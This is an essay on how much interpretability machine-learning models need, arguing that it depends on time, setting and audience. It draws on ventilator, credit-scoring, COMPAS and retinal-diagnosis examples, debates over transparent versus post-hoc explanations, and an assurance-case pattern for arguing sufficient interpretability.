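# How the interpretability a machine-learning model needs depends on time, setting and audience

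## What it means for a model to be interpretable enough

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model works or why it gave a particular output. These models can be hard to understand because they learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and those patterns can involve thousands of variables. Engineers can measure how often a model is right and still be unable to follow how it reaches an answer. Organisations now use these models in medicine, lending, transport and criminal justice, where the people who rely on an output, approve the system or live with the result often want more than an accuracy figure. An explanation that helps one of these people can be useless to another, because they want different things.

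Deciding when to take an intensive-care patient off a mechanical ventilator is a hard clinical judgement. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes two neural networks (models built from layers of simple connected units) that predict whether a patient will be ready in the next hour. A clinician at the bedside must act on one patient's prediction or set it aside, so she needs to know immediately what drove it. A regulator deciding whether to approve the product wants to know, before any hospital uses it, what the model depends on across all patients. If a patient comes off the ventilator too early and later deteriorates, an investigator has to reconstruct the prediction for that patient and find out whether the same fault could recur in others.

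The accuracy of the two networks does not show how they differ. Both learned from 1,839 hospital admissions, and they scored 86.5% and 87.1% on 231 further admissions. McDermid and colleagues then applied DeepLIFT, which scores how much each input matters to a network. The first network gave almost no weight to age and gender, while the second gave them noticeably more. The first also gave more weight to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. A regulator would want to know about these differences, but McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since a model that ignores a characteristic can still treat people differently because of it.

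### The basic terms

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person in words or pictures they can understand. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) uses Tim Miller's definition, "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". Neither definition specifies which human, but *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) ties the degree of interpretability to a given person and task. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, takes a similar view and adds that the observer's background knowledge and task determine what counts as a meaningful understanding.

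The related term "explainability" has no settled meaning. Zhong found that some writers consider a model self-explanatory if people can understand it, others hold that explainable models are interpretable but not the reverse, and a large group use the two words interchangeably. Interpretability in the broad sense covers both models that people can read directly and explanations added afterwards. Sufficient interpretability means enough understanding, of the right kind, for a stated purpose in a stated context. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) use a claim of this sort as the top-level claim of a reusable safety argument and divide context into time, setting and audience.

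A transparent model is simple or structured enough for a person to understand directly. Under the strict test Lipton (2016) gives in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a person must be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A short decision tree passes, but a very deep tree, or a linear formula with a huge number of inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so the type of model doesn't guarantee transparency. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) argues that even small transparent models are interpretable only to people with the relevant technical and domain knowledge. For example, a ten-line decision tree about ventilator settings that an intensive-care doctor understands easily might mean nothing to the patient's family.

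A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It lets a developer keep a complicated model, but it is often an approximation. Explanations can be local, covering one output such as the prediction for a single patient, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole.

Fidelity, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, is separate from ease of understanding, and Ward and Habli cite evidence that developers may have to trade one against the other. Lipton describes a system in which a second model learned to produce verbal explanations by imitating what human players had said about their own moves. Those explanations could sound plausible and still misdescribe the first model's decisions. Even high measured fidelity is not a complete safeguard. Ward and Habli point out that several quite different explanations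 can fit the same model equally well, and that a slight change in the input can produce a very different explanation. Under the definition in *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), an explanation must be provably correct and must measurably help its recipient. Read strictly, this definition would exclude most post-hoc explanations of neural networks.

### Forms an explanation can take

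Feature importance gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Some methods mask or alter inputs and record how the output changes, while others calculate how steeply the output changes with each input. For images, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the influential pixels. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

A counterfactual describes a similar case in which the model would give a different output. For the ventilator model, it might show which changes in a patient's condition would turn "not ready" into "ready". Designers try to keep the change as small as possible, but in 2021 McDermid and colleagues still considered how to measure its size an open research problem.

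Explanation by similar example retrieves past cases that the model represents in nearly the same way as the present one. It compares the network's internal activity for each case and picks the nearest neighbours. Doctors reason similarly when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. It can approximate the complicated model as a whole or only near one input. LIME, a widely used method, does the latter. It makes many small variations on a single input, collects the complicated model's outputs for them, and fits a simple formula to those outputs, assuming that such a formula will fit near that input.

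Researchers can analyze a network by looking for what its individual units or layers respond to. Lipton describes an early example from 2015, in which researchers repeatedly adjusted an image to strengthen the activity of chosen units. Dog faces appeared all over the image, probably because the network had been trained on many animal photographs.

### Time, setting and audience

Time covers when the recipient needs the explanation and how long they have to use it. Leue and colleagues formalise the timing by comparing *t_E*, the time of the explanation, with *t_X*, the time of the event it concerns. The explanation can come before the event (*t_E* < *t_X*), at the same time (*t_E* = *t_X*) or afterwards (*t_E* > *t_X*). Doshi-Velez and Kim emphasise how long the recipient has. Someone deciding at a bedside must grasp an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist studying a large biological dataset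 may have days. The speed of the method also matters. DeepLIFT took a minute or two on a modest computer to produce the charts for the ventilator networks, which would matter little to a regulator but would be too slow for a driver in traffic.

Setting covers where the model is used, the workload, the stakes, how much control a human keeps and what other safeguards exist. Ward and Habli give an everyday example of getting the setting wrong, in which engineers can generate explanations of a diagnostic tool but the doctors can't access them in the clinic.

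Audience means the people who must understand the explanation, what they know, and why they need it. Job titles are only a rough guide to purpose, since the same clinician may want to check a prediction before acting on it one day and check that the product complies with regulation on another.

Each of these can change while the other two stay put, at least approximately:

- The same care workers, in the same workplace, want guidance they can act on in the middle of an urgent task and teaching material when things are quiet, so *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes a system that switches between the two.
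- The same doctor, with the same minute to decide, needs less from an explanation on a ward where she can test the patient's breathing herself than in a place where the model's output is all she has.
- At the same bedside and the same moment, the doctor wants to know whether to trust the prediction and the patient wants to know whether there are grounds to challenge it.

The care workers are an imperfect example, because a quiet period changes their workload as well as the time they have. Outside a laboratory, time, setting and audience rarely vary independently.

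### Which form, and how much of it

People who ask whether a model is "interpretable enough" often confuse the form of explanation a person needs with the level. The form is the kind of explanation that bears on what the person wants to know, and the level is how detailed, faithful and dependable that explanation must be. An investigator who has only a global ranking of inputs has the wrong form for reconstructing one prediction, and a more precise ranking will not help. A clinician whose counterfactuals are accurate for seven patients in ten has a suitable form, but the explanations may not be dependable enough.

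*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the distinction matters. The researchers interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each participant saw three local explanations of one applicant's score: feature importance, a counterfactual, and a response curve, which shows how the score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed fixed. No single explanation was enough to answer all four of the interviewers' questions.

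| Question about the applicant | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Response curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered most to this score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this input's current value raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value of this input raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What change would bring the score to a target? | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants mostly understood what an explanation showed, but when it lacked the answer to a question, they seldom noticed and filled the gap with their own assumptions. For example, all nine inferred an input's importance from the shape of its response curve, and seven assumed that the inputs changed in the smallest counterfactual had mattered most. The interviewers then put all three explanations on one screen so that every answer was available, but participants tended to stay with the explanation they liked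 and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that fetched a suitable explanation for each question also often left the misreadings in place.

Nine interviews are weak evidence for that, but a follow-up online study with 316 people confirmed the underlying misreading. Participants could answer "cannot tell from this explanation", and those who had seen only the explanation and a short note about it chose that answer for 28.7% of the unanswerable questions about feature importance and 16.4% of those about response curves. The figures were 49.7% and 34.3% after practice with a chatbot that pointed out each mismatch between question and explanation, and 65.7% and 60.6% when the chatbot also supplied an explanation that fit the question. Participants in that last group also did better than the baseline on answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" every time.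 However, no online group received extra explanations without the warning, so only the interviews support the claim that providing more explanations is not enough by itself. The study also did not test whether clinicians or regulators would make the same errors, since its participants were mainly lay people judging credit decisions.

The level of interpretability needed is harder to specify. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" in his test is subjective, and Zhong gives definitions but no scale of measurement. The purpose narrows the choice, though. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards with one that can't permit any. Engineers on the second project may instead prioritise transparency that lets them predict what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that some systems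 need no explanation, either because their errors have no serious consequences or because people have studied and used them long enough to trust them. Their examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Conceptual argument can show that two people need different explanations of the same model, but not how often this happens or how much harm a mismatch does. A safety-assurance argument sets out what a developer would have to demonstrate for a particular use, but someone still has to demonstrate it. Technical standards and laws specify what an organisation must provide and to whom, yet an organisation can comply fully without helping its audience understand the model.

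Finding out whether people understand requires studying people, which researchers seldom do. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers by searching for keywords about explainability and interpretability. Only 128 of them (0.7%) reported a human study of any kind. A keyword search also picks up papers that never claimed to help anyone understand anything, so the share is probably higher among papers that do make that claim, but it would have to be many times higher to be reassuring.

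Human studies also differ in what they can prove. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank experiments with real users doing their own task as the strongest test of whether an explanation works, and also the most expensive. Simplified tasks with lay volunteers let an experimenter vary one thing, such as the time allowed, but the result may not hold in a hospital ward or a control room. Field studies and accident investigations record what people do under actual working conditions, where several causes usually change at once. Developers of large language models who publish case reports have unusual access to a model's internal workings, but they also have a stake in what they report.

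## The conceptual argument for context, and the objections to it

Definitions that tie interpretability to a person and a task rest on a view about why people want explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need them when the formal problem a model solves leaves out something important in practice, which they call incompleteness. For example, developers may train a clinical model to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drugs. The model can still score very well, but a doctor who can follow its reasoning is more likely to notice the omission.

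Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can measure and reason with. They can put a number on the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but not on a failure that nobody listed or a bias that nobody thought of. The kind of incompleteness also varies from one use to another. A self-driving car meets too many situations for anyone to test them all, while a lender may have an idea of fairness too abstract to write into code. An explanation that exposes one of these gaps may not help with the other.

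Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the explanation a task needs depends on which part of the problem is incomplete, how incomplete it is, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. Expertise matters partly because it changes how people group information. A clinician who thinks of autism and ADHD as two developmental conditions has less to keep track of than someone who sees two unrelated diagnoses. Experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may care only whether the decisions are ethical.

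To test these hypotheses, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a grid with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, which researchers could use to work out which features of a task matter. Each cell would require a study in a real application, so they expected the grid to be expensive.

### Roles and the questions they raise

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability relative to a person. It is the degree to which someone gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and in anything else the system provides about its workings and training data. The paper describes six roles, and one person can hold several. For example, a driver using a route-planning app enters the destination, chooses the route and is affected by the result.

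Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds the question that each role mainly asks, using the cognitive scientist David Marr's account of explanation. *What* a system does is a matter of which outputs follow from which inputs. *Why* it does so depends on the pattern in the world that it has picked up, such as a link between low income and missed repayments. *How* concerns the internal steps, and *where* concerns the hardware that carries them out. For a system that scores loan applicants, the roles and questions line up roughly like this:

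| Role | Who holds it | What they want to know | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | The owners of the system and the engineers who build it | How to improve its performance | How, sometimes where |
| Operators | Staff who enter applicants' details | Whether they have given it the right inputs | What |
| Executors | Senior staff responsible for lending decisions | Whether acting on the score is a good decision | Why |
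| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the lender refused, and how to challenge or change that | Why |
| Data-subjects | Past borrowers whose records trained the system | How the system uses their data | Why |
| Examiners | A regulator or ombudsman | Whether the system complies, or what happened in a past case | Why |

Zednik illustrates the difference between *what* and *why* with a story he thinks is probably apocryphal. A neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks, but the photographs all showed friendly tanks on a sunny day and enemy tanks on a cloudy one. An operator who only wanted the right labels would have been satisfied, but a commander deciding whether to fire would need to know that the network was responding to the weather.

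Zednik also takes up a definition of opacity by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque relative to an agent *X* at time *t* if *X* does not know at *t* everything relevant to explaining it. The definition leaves out how long *X* has to find out. But Humphreys also has a stricter notion for systems that an agent could not come to know in practice, and Zednik counts limited time among the reasons an agent could not.

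Timing matters most clearly for examiners who investigate a past output. Tomsett and colleagues argue that these examiners should get exactly the explanation that was available at the time of the decision. The system's operator then has to store the explanations or be able to regenerate them, which could be very costly for a model that keeps updating itself.

Roles can conflict too. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may not want to explain that much, for fear that applicants will game the system.

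However, roles and questions match only loosely. Zednik argues that data-subjects should ask *why* rather than *how*, partly because the processes that handle their data belong to the company. But Tomsett and colleagues point out that someone considering having their data deleted may want to know whether deletion would change anything. A neural network stays the same until someone retrains it, whereas a model that compares each new case with stored records changes as soon as a record is deleted. To know which applies, a data-subject has to know something about how the system works.

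### Knowledge and goals instead of roles

Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a doctor uses a diagnostic model, since the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient decides whether to have it. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that such cases show a problem with classifying people by role, because a doctor and a patient can share a role and still need different explanations, given their different medical knowledge. Sorting people into experts and novices doesn't solve this, because it puts everyone on a single scale and leaves out what people learn from experience.

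Suresh and colleagues instead describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theories from textbooks), instrumental (skill in using tools) or personal (lived experience). It can concern machine learning, the subject the data are about, or the wider surroundings, including the society in which people use the model. An experienced intensive-care nurse might have all three kinds of knowledge about ventilators and none about neural networks. A patient might have no formal knowledge of either but remember what it was like to come off a ventilator too early.

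Needs come at three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below them are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- checking that it complies with standards
- working out how to act on an output
- justifying an action to someone else
- finding out how it uses one's data
- learning about the subject itself
- contesting a decision

The bottom level consists of tasks such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or detecting discrimination. A task can serve several objectives. A doctor may judge a prediction's reliability to decide on treatment, and the patient's lawyer may do the same months later to contest that treatment.

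Separating people's needs from their expertise is useful in practice because people with no training in machine learning may be the first to see that a model is making mistakes about them, although developers usually treat debugging as their own job. A designer who inferred needs from expertise would never give those people a debugging tool.

To check their scheme, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers and found that each kind of knowledge and each need in it appeared in more than one paper. Twenty-one papers discussed debugging and the same number discussed justifying actions, but only seven discussed contesting a decision and six discussed how a system uses people's data. The counts measure what researchers write about, so they can't establish whether a person with more formal knowledge needs a different explanation from a person with less.

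The scheme is also harder to use. Three kinds of knowledge about three subjects, combined with seven objectives, give 63 combinations before anyone considers time or setting. No developer will design for all of them, so roles are still a sensible starting point, as long as the developer then asks what the people in each role know and want.

### When an explanation is worth the time it takes

Even when we know who needs an explanation, whether they should stop to read it can depend on the setting. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how.

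Suppose a model errs in 10% of cases. The person using it catches 30% of its errors without an explanation and 60% with one. The explanation takes 40 seconds to read, and each missed error costs 1,000 units. The average cost of missed errors is then:

- without the explanation, 0.10 × 0.70 × 1,000 = 70 units a case
- with the explanation, 0.10 × 0.40 × 1,000 = 40 units a case

The explanation saves 30 units a case before counting the delay. It takes 40 seconds to read, so reading it is worthwhile only if each second of delay loses less than 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 units.

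| | Routine work | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay per second | 0.1 | 2 |
| Saving from extra errors caught | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of 40 seconds' delay | 4 | 80 |
| Net result per case | +26 | −50 |

The model, the explanation and the reader are the same in both columns. More generally, reading the explanation is worthwhile when *p*(*d*₁ − *d*₀)*L* > *ct*. Here *p* is the model's error rate, *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the shares of errors the reader catches without and with the explanation, *L* is the loss from a missed error, *c* is the loss per second of delay and *t* is the reading time in seconds.

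A shorter explanation might be worth reading in the emergency case. If the reader still caught just as many errors, she would have to finish it in less than 15 seconds. If she caught only 45% of errors, the saving would halve and she would have to finish in under 7.5 seconds.

The emergency may also make mistakes more harmful. If a missed error does more than about 2,667 units of harm, the full 40-second explanation is worth reading even when each second of delay does 2 units of harm. So high stakes could be a reason to read an explanation or to skip it, depending on whether mistakes or delays do more harm.

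The audience matters in the same way. If an expert already catches 55% of errors unaided and an explanation raises that to 60%, she gains only 5 units a case, barely more than the 4 units lost to delay in routine work.

The calculation leaves out correct outputs that the reader wrongly rejects. The model is right in 90% of cases, so if each wrongful rejection also costs 1,000 units, an explanation that makes her reject an extra 3.3% of correct outputs cancels the 30-unit saving. An explanation could also make errors harder to catch by making a wrong answer sound convincing. The real figures for these effects can only come from experiments.

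### Rudin's case for transparent models

The example assumes that the explanation describes the model well enough to help. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that nobody should rely on this assumption when lives or liberty are at risk. She uses "post-hoc explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the first model would be unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in 10% of cases and users can't tell which, they have no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

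Matching a model's outputs isn't enough to explain how it works either. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a model that uses race can closely reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. ProPublica's model might have summarised the scores well but misdescribed how COMPAS produced them.

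Rudin wants developers to use transparent models instead, and she denies that this usually costs accuracy. A model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%, and readable models helped her team find mistakes in the data. Simple models also leave less room for typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them independently, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, an omission a judge could see at a glance in a transparent model.

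The argument about imperfect imitation applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A partial statement about a model can still be completely true. For example, an engineer can check the statement "a different age would not have changed this output" by running the model again with the age changed. The statement leaves out nearly everything about how the model works, but a clinician might still find it useful.

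*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand what a system does, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a hospital ward and a courtroom.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for structured data, where each input already means something to a person. She says interpretability is much harder to define for images, but she thinks developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists ten technical challenges, including optimising small decision trees and getting neural networks to represent different concepts separately. A hospital that accepts Rudin's argument may therefore find that nobody has yet built the transparent model it needs.

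Rudin accepts more dependence on context than her title suggests. She calls interpretability domain-specific and says it can have no all-purpose definition. Her rule also depends on the setting, since it applies only when the stakes are high. But she rejects the idea that a developer can make up for an unfaithful explanation by adapting it to its audience.

### Whether tested performance is enough

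London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, questions whether doctors need the explanation at all. He examines the demand that experts and expert systems justify each recommendation by causal knowledge and the principles of their field, which doctors often can't do themselves. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argues that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing of what a treatment achieves is a better guide than a plausible account of how it works, and that the same is true of models.

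London gives another reason to distrust a doctor's sense that an explanation sounds wrong. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he says that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them. On this view, a doctor who overrules an accurate model because its reasoning looks odd may harm her patients.

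Maya Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified or nondiscriminatory decisions, and there may be other ways to get it. An auditor who can detect discrimination by comparing a model's outputs for different groups may not need to understand the algorithm.

The break-even example shows how strong this position can be. If testing established that the model erred in 1% of cases instead of 10%, the explanation would save only 3 units a case, less than the 4 units that reading it would cost even in routine work. Doshi-Velez and Kim make the same concession when they exempt systems that have been thoroughly studied and validated in real use from the need for interpretability.

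But a test covers only the measures and conditions that somebody chose. Grote writes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine can undermine efforts to make sure a model works beyond the data it came from and to help clinicians and machines decide well together. A model might do well in one hospital because it depends on a quirk of that hospital's records. London could reasonably reply that the model should be tested in a second hospital, but the testers have to know which differences between hospitals matter, and looking at what the model depends on is one way to find out.

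The second purpose is harder for London to deal with. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that the benefit of an accurate system depends on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, so a slightly less accurate system that they understand could do more good. London's own standard suggests settling this by measuring results for patients when doctors use each system. If the interpretable one does better, someone who cares about tested performance should choose it.

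A model's average performance also doesn't explain why it failed in a particular case, so London's argument is much more convincing for a doctor choosing a treatment than for an investigator who has to prevent the next accident.

Performance still depends on context. A model performs well for a particular group of patients, on a particular task, with a particular degree of human supervision, and a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. In a 2025 review of the arguments about medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That distinction depends on human control, which is part of the setting. Krishnan's advice to start from the purpose also supports considering context, since different people have different purposes.

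### A minimum that institutions owe

The arguments so far justify an explanation only if it leads to better decisions. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts instead from what institutions owe the people they make decisions about. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model for identifying poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Even if the model had been accurate, they could not have known how to keep their jobs or whether they had grounds to object.

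Vredenburgh says that such people lack informed self-advocacy, which involves being able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She applies the right only to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, because these have serious power over their lives.

The explanation a person needs depends on what she wants to be able to do. Someone planning ahead needs to know what generally causes the outcome she wants, such as which financial habits make people more likely to repay loans. Someone challenging a decision needs to know the rule behind it and the reasons for that rule.

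Evidence that something went wrong isn't enough if the person can't act on it, as Kyle Behm's case shows. Several employers turned him down for low-skill jobs after personality tests, and he learned only that he had scored "red" on one, which he heard from a friend. His father, a retired lawyer, could turn that into a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family.

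A simple explanation may leave out what matters, and most people can't use a detailed one without an expert's help. Tailoring explanations to each person would be too expensive for the institution. Vredenburgh proposes high-level rules that are approximately true, with free access to experts who help people use them.

She gives the example of an Australian system for detecting welfare fraud, which spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work, whose actual income varied. Anyone who knew the rule could spot the flaw, even without a detailed account of their own case.

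In that example, the rule was simple and the institution could state it exactly. A neural network has no such rule, and Vredenburgh relies partly on simpler models fitted to its outputs, the kind of model Rudin objects to. An applicant might follow an approximate rule for a year without benefiting.

Explaining what causes people to repay loans avoids that problem, since it describes the world and not the network. But if an applicant becomes more likely to repay, the network's output may not reflect the change.

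*No right to an explanation* raises a more basic disagreement, arguing that people have no moral right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. What the law requires is a separate question.

Of the three rival views, Vredenburgh's puts the firmest limit on context. Her right to explanation restricts whose purposes an institution may ignore. A lender, for example, could not use the break-even calculation to refuse a rejected applicant an explanation because it would not improve lending decisions. What the right requires can still vary widely with the kind of institution, what people need to do, and whether they are looking ahead or back. She also requires the burden of providing explanations to be tolerable.

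### Whether fidelity can vary

Rudin and Vredenburgh can both accept that a judge and a defendant need explanations that differ in form and detail. It's less clear whether the judge can make do with a less accurate explanation.

There is a good argument for a fixed minimum. Vredenburgh says that explanations have to be true to be useful, because someone who acts on a false one may change her behaviour for nothing or challenge the wrong mistake. Leue and colleagues' definition is stricter still, requiring explanations to be provably correct. Yet Vredenburgh also accepts rules that are only approximately true, and Zednik thinks that approximations can be useful even though they always risk misrepresenting the system. Accepting some inaccuracy means that someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

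Even measured fidelity depends on where people use the explanation, so a single figure won't settle the question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a surrogate matches a model's outputs in 90 of 100 cases, and that eight of the ten mismatches fall among the 20 borderline cases. The surrogate then matches the model in 78 of the 80 clear cases (97.5%) but only 12 of the 20 borderline ones (60%). A doctor who reads explanations only for borderline cases is relying on much less faithful explanations than the 90% figure suggests.

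Different audiences also need different kinds of fidelity. A surrogate that reliably matches the model's outputs might be good enough for a bank clerk who wants to know which applications will probably fail. A regulator who wants to know whether the model uses race needs evidence about what the model itself computes, because a surrogate can produce the same outputs from different inputs.

People in a hurry still need accurate explanations. A doctor with ten seconds is less able to notice a misleading statement than an investigator with ten weeks, so she depends more on each statement being right. If the developer has to cut something from her explanation, it should be detail. "The main reason was shallow breathing" can omit a great deal, but it has to be true of the prediction for this patient. The investigator can work with a rougher approximation, as long as she knows it is one and has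 time to check it against the model.

A reasonable minimum, then, is that an explanation must not mislead its users about what they will act on, and that they must know how far to rely on it. This condition can be the same everywhere, but the accuracy needed to meet it will depend on the decision, the cases users see and their chances of catching a mistake. Rudin would probably say that post-hoc explanations rarely meet it in high-stakes work. She may be right, but a developer can only find out by testing the explanation on the cases and questions people will use it for.

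## An assurance argument for sufficient interpretability

A developer who believes that a model's explanations are good enough still has to convince someone else, such as a regulator or a hospital's safety team. In aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, engineers often use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a given context. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Burr and Leslie (2021) point out in *Ethical Assurance* that writing the argument down lets colleagues and outside auditors find gaps in the evidence and weak steps in the reasoning.

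Engineers can turn an argument that has survived this scrutiny into a pattern, a template with blanks for the details of the next project. Ward and Habli adapted an earlier pattern for medical diagnosis to produce one for interpretability, with this top claim:

> The {ML model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}.

"ML" stands for machine learning, and the braces mark what the developer has to fill in. The model can be one network, part of one, or a whole system. The developer replaces "interpretable" with a specific kind of understanding, such as a local explanation of each output, and replaces the context with a time, a setting and an audience. The developer first has to decide why the project needs interpretability, because a project that needs it to investigate accidents will make a different claim from one that needs it to treat patients.

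The pattern is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the 1990s. Rectangles contain claims, circles refer to evidence, and arrows link each claim to whatever supports it. A diamond marks a claim that needs more support. The diagram makes it easy to see what an argument relies on, but it doesn't show whether a piece of evidence, such as a user study, is any good.

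### Method, context and format

The developer supports the top claim by arguing that the explanations use the right method, reach people in the right context and come in the right format.

The claim about method is that the method gives the kind of understanding specified in the top claim and is faithful enough to the model for the context. Ward and Habli want developers to check separately whether explanations satisfy the people who receive them, whether they match the model's workings, and whether they contain the relevant information. A survey of doctors' satisfaction would cover only the first, since a doctor might be satisfied with an explanation that misdescribes the model.

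To support the claim about context, the developer must show that explanations reach the people who need them, when and where they need them. Explanations should be timed so that they don't interrupt or confuse people, and many outputs may need none. A diagnostic tool might explain every prediction to a clinician, while a self-driving car might only have to produce an explanation after an incident. The claim about format is that those people can understand the explanations.

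This division comes from research on software that adapts to its users. Fischer (2012), in *Context-Aware Systems*, argues that most people are short of attention rather than information, so a system should be selective about what it gives them. He lists five things it has to get right, and they correspond closely to the parts of the pattern:

| What has to be right, for Fischer | Part of the pattern | What the developer must show |
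|---|---|---|
| Information | Method | The explanation covers what people need to know and is faithful enough |
| Time | Context | It arrives when they need it |
| Place | Context | They can get it where they need it |
| Person | Context | It reaches the people who need it |
| Way | Format | They can understand it in that form |

Fischer puts "right" in quotation marks because he thinks there is usually no simple right or wrong. Ward and Habli drop the quotation marks but don't provide a test for what is right either.

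Fischer also counts the objective of an interaction as part of its context. In the pattern, the developer considers the objective at the start, but the top claim has no blank for it. This could be a problem when one person has two purposes, because she could need a different explanation for each even though the entries for time, setting and audience are the same.

Some parts of context are also much easier to record than others. Fischer observes that a computer can often detect who is using it, where and when, but has more difficulty finding out which concepts they know and what they intend. Similarly, developers filling in the pattern can easily document that an explanation appeared on a doctor's screen at 10:15, but would find it harder to document that she understood it.

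### An eye-disease system that clinicians can partly follow

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system for diagnosing retinal disease that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2018. It has two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the eye into a map of the eye's tissues. The second uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels.

The top claim is that the system's logic is transparent to retinal clinicians, in the clinic, alongside each diagnosis. Like the system, clinicians normally identify the tissues before making a diagnosis, so they can follow its steps and read the map it produces between them. Ward and Habli presume that DeepMind could have achieved the same accuracy without the map, which would mean it was added for the clinicians' benefit.

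They say that the map is faithful by definition, because it is part of the system and not a later approximation. This is an advantage over most post-hoc explanations. If a clinician sees that the map has mislabelled some fluid, she knows that the second network worked from a mistake. But she can't see why the first network produced the map it did or how the second turned it into a diagnosis.

The evidence in the diagram is the structure of the system and the map itself. This is good evidence that clinicians have something they could understand, but it doesn't show how often they notice a faulty map, or whether a neat map makes them trust a wrong diagnosis. Ward and Habli say the design increased clinicians' understanding and trust, but their argument includes no measurement of either.

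### The same system in an investigation

A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on its context. Suppose the system recommends a routine referral for a patient who needs urgent treatment, and the patient loses some of her sight. Weeks later, an investigator asks why the second network chose that referral. The networks and the map are the same as before, but much of the support has gone:

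| Claim | Clinician reading a new scan | Investigator examining the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Right type of explanation | The map shows what the second network worked from | The map doesn't show how the network got from there to a routine referral |
| Faithful enough | The map is part of the system | Nothing explains the second network, so there is no explanation to assess |
| Right time | The map appears with the diagnosis | The map is available only if the hospital kept it |
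| Right setting | Clinicians can see the map in the clinic | The investigator needs access to the hospital's records |
| Right audience | Retinal clinicians can read the map | The investigator may need a clinician's help |
| Right format | The map suits the way clinicians work | The map is readable but answers a different question |

The claims about time, setting and audience are fairly easy to repair. The hospital could store each map with a record of which version of the networks was running, and a clinician could help the investigator read the map. The claims about method are harder to repair because they require an explanation that doesn't exist yet.

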